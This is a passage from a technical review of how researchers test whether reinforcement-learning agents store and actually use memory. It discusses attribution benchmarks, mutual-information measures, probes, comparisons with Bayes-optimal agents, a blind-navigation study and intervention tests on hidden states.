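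The POPGym Arcade networks are different because most of them don't play perfectly, and several actions may be equally good. This leaves more room for unnecessary memory to affect what they do.

### Testing attribution over time

Researchers have tested other attribution methods on artificial sequences where they know which time steps carry the signal. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated sequences of 50 time steps with 50 measurements at each step. Inside a known block, they added a constant to the measurements for one class and subtracted it for the other. They made 70 datasets this way and trained several types of network to tell the classes apart.

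Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify the informative measurements, even though the networks were right more than 95% of the time. The methods were better at finding the right time steps, but gave high scores to nearly all the measurements in them. For LSTMs, hiding the inputs that a method scored highly was not clearly more damaging than hiding random inputs.

Ismail and colleagues improved the results by scoring time steps and measurements separately. They hid each time step to see how much the attribution scores changed, did the same for each measurement within the important steps, and multiplied the two results. An agent in the Mode Counter Environment receives only one number per step, so important steps can't be confused with important measurements there.

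They also point out that a network may not need all the informative inputs. A method that correctly leaves out the inputs the network ignored would then get a lower score.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used simpler sequences with one number at each of 150 steps. These consisted of random noise plus a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, that lasted 30 or 60 steps. The two classes differed in either the strength or the length of the pattern. The researchers tested three attribution methods and judged them in two ways:

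- whether the highest scores fell within the pattern
- whether replacing the highest-scoring steps reduced the network's confidence more than replacing the lowest-scoring ones

The two judgements often contradicted each other and were only weakly correlated. In seven of eight datasets, the methods located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer.

Part of the difficulty may come from how the right answer is defined. If the classes differ only in the length of the pattern, the shorter one is identified by the pattern stopping early. Evidence of that lies partly outside the pattern, so a method that pointed to it would score lower.

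Baer (2026) makes such tests easier to run with *xaitimesynth*, software that generates sequences of this kind, records where the pattern is and calculates the standard scores. *TimeSliver* (2026) also compares attribution scores with known time steps. In another test, it keeps only the highest-scoring steps, trains new networks on them and measures the networks' accuracy. This shows whether those steps contain enough information to solve the task, but not whether the original network used them.

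### What should attribution find in Tracker?

The Mode Counter Environment allows a more exact test, because its rules determine how a perfect policy would respond to any change in its observations. In the Tracker episode shown earlier, the numbers at steps 0 to 7 are 0.61, 0.12, 0.88, 0.40, 0.07, 0.19, 0.93 and 0.55, and the correct action at step 7 is 4. The table below shows what a perfect policy would do at step 7 if one of these numbers moved to a different quarter. A dash marks the quarter the number is already in.

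| Step of the changed number | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 4 | **3** |
| 5 | – | **3** | **3** | 4 |
| 6 | **3** | **2** | **3** | – |

Changing the number at step 1, 2, 4 or 7 never affects the action, because the policy ignores it.

The number at step 0 is a harder case. The policy uses it to decide when to look next, but changing it alone doesn't alter this decision, because the policy happens to return to its original timing. An attribution method that changes one input at a time should therefore give step 0 a score of zero for this decision, even though the policy used that number earlier. A designer has to define importance before marking that score right or wrong.

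Gradients have a different problem, because a perfect policy responds only to the quarter that a number falls in. Changing 0.93 to 0.94 has no effect, so the gradient of the policy's choice is zero almost everywhere, even for the number at step 6, which the policy has just used. In a trained network, the gradients would reflect small changes in confidence, and recall density would turn these into shares that add up to 100%. Replacing a number entirely, rather than changing it slightly, is a better test in this environment.

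### Measuring memory in bits

Memory use can also be estimated from behaviour alone. Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, do this with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how many bits of information one quantity gives about another. Let X(t) be the current observation, A(t) the action, and Z(t) the observation, action and reward at step t together. Then

M(0) = I(A(t); X(t))

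M(i) = I(A(t); Z(t−i) | X(t), Z(t−1), …, Z(t−i+1))

M(0) is the information the current observation gives about the action. M(1) is what the previous step adds, M(2) is what the step before that adds, and so on. For a reactive policy, all values after M(0) are zero.

Dann and colleagues prove that the sum M(1) + M(2) + … is a lower bound on the logarithm of the number of memory states needed to reproduce the policy. With a limited number of recorded games, chance patterns can make the estimates too high. To correct for this, the researchers replace the recorded actions with random ones 100 times and count a result as significant only if it reaches the 95th percentile of these random results.

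One study measured memory use in DQN policies for 49 Atari games, using 10,000 recorded games for each. These policies receive the last four images at every step, so the three older images act as a small memory. The policies' use of these older images varied sharply from game to game, although the memory was the same size in all of them.

The Mode Counter Environment shows how close the lower bound comes to the true requirement. The values below follow from the rules for a perfect policy, with lifespans of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all time steps pooled, and each observation treated as one of four quarters. The action can depend directly on the current observation, so the relevant number of memory states is that of the smallest Mealy machine, which is 1 for Amnesia, 10 for Blind and 7 for Tracker.

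| Instance | Bits from the current observation | Bits added by the past | Bits needed to store the memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind | 0 | 1.85 | 3.32 |
| Tracker | 0.40 | 1.45 | 2.81 |

The method would correctly distinguish all three instances, but it would underestimate the memory that Blind and Tracker require. This is because it measures only how much information about the past helps predict the next action, and the agent also has to keep count for later actions.

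Pooling the time steps matters in Blind. At any one step, a perfect policy takes the same action in every episode, so the past can add no information about that action. Analyzing each step separately would therefore find no memory use. This is consistent with the formal definition, which gives the agent the step number, but Blind is difficult because the agent has to count steps.

Memory Lens would be useful in fully observable twins because a positive result would show that the policy's actions depend on the past, which recall density can't establish. But the method has to observe the same situations many times, and detailed images rarely repeat. A result of zero is also hard to interpret, because in a deterministic game such as Pong, where the current image can identify the exact moment, an open-loop policy would appear to use no memory even though it ignores the screen.

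## Can probes tell stored information from used information?

Probes alone can't tell stored information from used information, because they detect only what a network stores. Researchers have given agents information that a good policy should ignore, compared trained networks with ideal agents whose memory they understand completely, and moved one agent's memory into another. These methods give better evidence, but much of it is still about what a network stores rather than what it uses.

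### How to train a probe

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated houses without vision. One of their probes tests whether an agent's memory records collisions. The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision if it tried to move forward and its position changed less than usual.

The researchers trained the probe as follows:

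1. They let the trained agent navigate, recorded its hidden state after each action, and labelled each state according to whether the action caused a collision. They used a million of these records.
2. They rescaled each of the 3,072 numbers in the hidden state to the same average and spread.
3. They trained a simple classifier on the records, leaving the agent unchanged. If h is the hidden state, the classifier computes w · h + k, where training sets the weights w and the constant k. A positive result means "collision".
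4. They tested the classifier on new records.

The probe was 98% accurate, and 96% accurate when it used only ten of the 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing. A stricter comparison would account for how often the agent collides. If it collided on a tenth of steps, a probe that always answered "no collision" would be 90% accurate.

This procedure doesn't examine what the agent does next. An agent that remembered its collisions but ignored them could produce the same score. The network may not even have learned to store the information, since untrained recurrent networks can hold a cue for many steps.

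A more powerful probe finds more information, but it may compute some of that information itself. If a hidden state records a series of coin flips, a large probe can count the heads even though the network never did. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

### A cue at one end of a corridor

The simplest recall task is the T-maze, which Bram Bakker proposed in 2001. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction at the other end. The cue is out of sight by the time the agent reaches the junction.

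*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) used a version with a reward of 4 for reaching the treasure and a penalty of 0.1 for hitting a wall or choosing the wrong arm. Every square between the start and the junction looks the same. The best policy moves right to the junction, then turns according to the cue, which takes one bit of memory.

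As in the interval-timing task, the agent's position could carry that bit if the corridor were two squares wide and the agent could observe which side it was on. It could walk along the upper side for "up" and the lower side for "down". This isn't possible in Lambrechts and colleagues' corridor, which is one square wide. Showing the agent the step number would create another loophole, because the agent could bump into a wall once if the cue is "up" and later infer the cue from its arrival time.

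Without such loopholes, reliably finding the treasure already proves that the agent stored and used the cue. A probe can help locate the cue in the hidden state, but a network may hold several copies, and the probe may find one that the policy doesn't use.

### How much of the belief does the network store?

Lambrechts and colleagues wanted to know how much a hidden state reveals about the whole belief. They trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate future reward in T-mazes and Mountain Hike. In Mountain Hike, the agent has to reach a mountain top but observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In the "varying" version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

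They measured the mutual information between hidden state h and belief b. This is hard to calculate directly, so they trained another network, T, to give a score to each pair of a hidden state and a belief. True pairs come from the same moment, while shuffled pairs combine a hidden state from one moment with a belief from another. For any scoring network,

I(h; b) ≥ E_true[T(h, b)] − log E_shuffled[e^T(h, b)]

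If the hidden state contained no information about the belief, the right-hand side could never exceed zero. Training T to maximize the right-hand side gives the estimate. In Mountain Hike, the exact belief is too complex to calculate, so the researchers represented it with a set of states sampled from it.

Mutual information measures every kind of dependence, as a probe of unlimited power would, so it includes information that the network's own output layer might be unable to read.

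Information about the belief rose during training, along with the average return. The table shows how closely the two were related across all five kinds of network:

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, length 50, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

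These correlations don't show that the stored information caused the higher returns, because training could have raised both separately.

The T-maze of length 50 provides a check on the estimates. Its 51 squares and two possible treasure locations make 102 situations, so the belief can carry at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The estimates for the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with an estimate below 5 bits earned the highest possible return.

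However, the task requires only one bit of memory. The other 5.67 bits describe the agent's position, which does not change the best action anywhere in the corridor. Position does affect the value estimate, because the treasure's discounted value rises from 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating future reward generally requires more information than acting well. A network could therefore encode its exact position, score 5.67 bits and retain nothing about the cue. The 5-bit threshold describes these trained networks, and we can infer little from it about what a policy needs.

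### Adding information that a good policy should ignore

The researchers then created a negative case by adding one or four variables that drift at random and do not affect the reward. At each step, the agent receives a noisy reading of each variable. The best estimate of their true values would combine old and new readings, but the agent can ignore the readings without losing any reward.

In the GRU, information about the relevant variables rose during training and information about the irrelevant ones fell. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. Most of the other networks behaved similarly. The exception was the bistable recurrent cell (BRC) in the T-maze, which didn't lose irrelevant information even with one extra variable. With four, it never gained relevant information, and its return stayed low.

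When four irrelevant variables were added to the T-maze, the GRU still held more information about them than about the maze at the end of training. Anyone who assumed that the network used whatever information could be read from it would conclude that it relied mainly on the random drift of those variables.

The comparison between the two amounts isn't quite fair, because the maze can supply at most 6.67 bits, while continuous variables have no such limit. Some of the irrelevant information also may not be memory. The researchers measure the hidden state after it has taken in the latest reading, which carries a lot of information about the current value. Since the drift and the reading errors both have a variance of 1, the latest reading alone gives about 3.6 bits at step 50 about an ideal agent's belief for one variable. A network that discarded each reading at the next step could still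 reach this figure. A stricter measure would count only the information that the hidden state adds to the latest reading.

The decline in irrelevant information is good evidence that training favours useful memories. It doesn't show whether the policy used the information that remained, because Lambrechts and colleagues didn't test whether altering the hidden states changed the agent's actions.

Tracker, the MCE instance that requires both memory and observation, already has a negative case of this kind. At most steps the agent receives a number that a perfect policy ignores. A researcher could train one probe to read the current mode and another to read the quarter of the previous uninformative number. If both succeed, the first result does not prove that the policy uses the mode, because the second probe also recovered information that the policy does not need.

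### Agents with a known memory

A researcher can also compare a network with an ideal agent whose memory can be derived mathematically. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) did this for networks trained by meta-learning in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Each episode presents a new task of the same type, such as a coin with an unknown bias, so the network has to learn about the task from what it observes during the episode.

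A Bayes-optimal agent does this as well as possible on average. For the coin, if every bias is equally likely at first, the agent only needs to count heads and tails, because the order of the flips doesn't affect its prediction. After H heads and T tails, it predicts heads with probability (H + 1)/(H + T + 2). After heads, tails, heads, that probability is 3/5.

The researchers used ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs. Each episode lasted 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers then used state machine simulation to test whether the networks' memories were also like those of the Bayes-optimal agents.

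Suppose that machine N updates its state s with the rule g_N(x, s) when it receives input x, and produces the output f_N(x, s). Machine M simulates N if there is a map φ from N's states to M's states such that

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)) and f_N(x, s) = f_M(x, φ(s))

for every state and input that can occur. This means that one can translate N's state into M's at any time, and M will then give the same output and move to the matching next state. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

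For trained networks the match is only approximate. The researchers gave both agents the same inputs and trained a small network to serve as φ. On new episodes, they then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones and how much the outputs differed.

Translating the network's state into the ideal agent's state is ordinary probing, but translating the other way is an intervention, because the researchers put the translated state into the trained network and checked how the network behaved. They set the main components of the network's state, which covered 88–97% of its variation, and replaced the rest with average values.

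Translation from the network to the ideal agent worked well, with small errors in both states and outputs. In the reverse direction, the outputs often differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the networks storing more than they need. The sequences HTH and THH give the same counts of heads and tails, but a network may represent them differently. One set of counts then corresponds to several network states, and φ can map it to only one of them. After 20 flips, there are 21 possible sets of counts and over a million possible sequences. The averaging of the minor components may also have contributed to the errors.

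The researchers also found that even untrained networks often had small state errors in the bandit tasks. A large random network tends to give each history its own state, which a flexible map can then translate. Sutter and colleagues found the same weakness in flexible alignment maps. Testing both directions, and outputs as well as states, makes it harder for an untrained network to pass.

NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) recommended accepting the paper but questioned its importance, because tasks with a known ideal solution "seem fundamentally different from problems of real significance". This objection applies to any test against a known answer, including the Mode Counter Environment.

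### Learning to predict as well as to act

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to hidden states that change over time. It compared a standard agent with one whose memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward. In both agents, a recurrent layer feeds a narrow bottleneck layer, which the policy uses to choose its action.

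They used six kinds of task:

- a two-armed bandit
- bandits whose payoffs change during the episode
- the Tiger problem, in which the agent has to choose the door that doesn't hide a tiger and can pay to listen first
- a version in which the tiger sometimes changes rooms
- an "oracle" bandit, in which one arm pays little but reveals which of ten others pays most
- a cart that has to find a hidden goal

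In the Tiger problem, the belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. If listening is accurate 80% of the time, hearing the tiger on the left once raises this probability from 50% to 80%, and hearing it there twice raises it to 94%. Hearing left, right, left gives 80% again, so a compact memory would represent this history the same way as a single "left".

Both agents played nearly optimally in most tasks. Only the predictive agent did so in the oracle bandit and in the hardest moving-tiger task, where listening was right 70% of the time.

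The table gives state errors for the bottleneck layer, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Network to belief: standard | Network to belief: predictive | Belief to network: standard | Belief to network: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, unequal payoffs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Moving tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
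| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Hidden-goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

When the researchers translated the belief into the network's state, the predictive agent had the smaller error in all six tasks. When they translated the state into the belief, as a probe does, the standard agent had the smaller average error in three of the six. A probe alone would therefore have missed the advantage of predictive training in those three tasks.

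The compact belief appeared in the bottleneck, not in the recurrent layer that carries information between steps. In these six tasks, the belief-to-network errors for the predictive agent's recurrent layer ranged from about 5 to 39. The network seems to store a less compact record of the past and compute the belief from it at each step.

This makes the bottleneck a better place to look for used information. The policy has no other input, so information missing from the bottleneck can't affect the current action, though information in the bottleneck may still go unused.

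Predictive training could also create unused memories. If Kuo and colleagues added Lambrechts and colleagues' drifting variables, predictive training would encourage their agent to remember them, because old readings help to predict new ones. This would be a useful negative case, because a probe would probably find the variables easily even though they would be useless to the policy.

### Finding the way without seeing

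Wijmans and colleagues' study uses navigation in houses, which is much closer to a practical task. The agent knows the goal's location, its own position and which way it is facing, but it receives no information about walls. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps.

The agents succeeded 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their efficiency score, which compares the length of their path with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 63%. A simple algorithm that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46%, even though the researchers always told it which way to turn.

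An agent without vision needs memory, because it can learn about walls only by bumping into them. The researchers tested this by rebuilding the agent's hidden state from only its most recent observations. With just the current observation, the agent almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the history covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. Cutting off older observations harmed the original policy, which is evidence that the policy used information from them, but the test doesn't identify that information.

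The need for memory also depends on how the agent is trained. Agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned near-perfect routes and stopped following walls. They succeeded every time in that house and never in a new one. They had learned the layout during training, so they didn't need to discover it in each episode.

To look for a map in the hidden state, the researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. They limited the drawing to areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true free space overlapped by the total area the two covered. The score averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for an untrained network taken along the same paths.

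The untrained network is an important control, but part of the map comes from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. The decoder had learned that houses have corridors, so it often drew a second wall parallel to one the agent had walked along. The researchers agree that the memory alone isn't enough to produce these maps. They found no convincing evidence of a readable map in agents that could see.

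The memories were also selective. The researchers trained another decoder to predict the agent's earlier positions, and it did worse on detours that looped back on themselves. These detours averaged 101 steps, so forgetting one could free up a lot of memory.

Finally, the researchers transplanted one agent's final hidden state, taken after it had reached the goal, into a second agent starting the same journey. The second agent had the same design, but the researchers had trained it separately to start from such memories. Its efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first agent. It took shortcuts, left out detours, and did equally well on the return journey.

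The contents of the trained memory account for about 13 points of this 22-point difference. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with the memory of an untrained network, still scored about 72%. They had some advantage over the first agent because the researchers left out journeys that the first agent had failed to complete.

The transplant is a stronger test than drawing a map, because it shows that the memory contains enough information to improve navigation. But the second agent had learned to use these memories, so it was a kind of probe too. Its shortcuts don't prove that the first agent used the same information in the same way.

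### Building a memory with known contents

Researchers could calibrate these methods on a network whose memory they designed. One candidate is the linear network that Zhao and colleagues built to reproduce beliefs in deterministic environments.

In the simplest case, the environment moves through its states in a fixed cycle. The network stores one number for each state and updates these numbers with

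w(t) = P · w(t−1) + ℓ(t)

where P moves each number to the next state in the cycle, and ℓ(t) contains the logarithm of the new observation's probability in each state. Suppose that a robot moves from room A to B to C and back to A, starting in an unknown room. A lamp is on with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in the others. The agent observes that the lamp is on, and one step later that it is off:

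| | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "on" | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| After the robot moves | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| After "off" | −3.22 | −0.45 | −1.83 |
| Belief | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

Exponentiating the third row and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives the belief. If actions affect the environment, using a different P for each action also works, provided that no action sends two states to the same next state. Zhao and colleagues also built an approximate version for environments that occasionally depart from their usual course. Its error rate in identifying the true state approaches zero as these departures become rarer.

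Zhao and colleagues built these networks to explain why linear memory works well, but they would also make good test cases. A designer could put two copies in one network, each tracking a different robot, and connect only the first copy to the policy. A probe should decode both robots' locations equally well, but a method meant to measure use should find that the policy doesn't use the second robot's location. The exact construction would work for Blind, where the modes follow a fixed order, but not for Tracker or Amnesia, where the next mode is random.

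### From reading a memory to changing it

To show that a policy uses what a probe reads, a researcher has to change that information and predict the effect. In the T-maze, this could work as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the cue from the hidden state h halfway along the corridor. A positive value of w · h + k means "up" and a negative value "down".
2. Replace h with h′ = h − 2(w · h + k) · w / ‖w‖². This reverses the sign of the probe's result and changes the hidden state as little as possible for a reversal of that size.
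3. Let the original policy continue from h′. If it uses this record of the cue, it should still walk to the junction but then turn the wrong way.
4. Repeat the test with random changes of the same size, which should not consistently reverse the turn.

If the agent still turns the correct way after the change, it may be using another copy of the cue, so the negative result applies only to the copy the probe found. If the agent starts bumping into walls, the change has probably damaged more than the cue. Swapping hidden states between two runs avoids unnatural states, but it exchanges all the stored information, not just the cue.

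The studies covered different parts of this procedure:

| Study | Untrained network as a control? | Irrelevant variables? | Change to the original network's memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | yes, at the start of training | yes | no |
| Mikulik and colleagues | yes | no | yes, replaced the state and checked the output |
| Kuo and colleagues | yes | no | yes, replaced the state and compared returns |
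| Wijmans and colleagues | yes | no | yes, removed older observations |

The changes in the last column affect the whole state or a long stretch of history. They show that the policy depends on its memory, and the two comparisons with ideal agents also test whether the network responds as the belief predicts. None of the changes isolates a single item, such as the cue in a T-maze or the location of one wall, and shows that the original policy acts on it.
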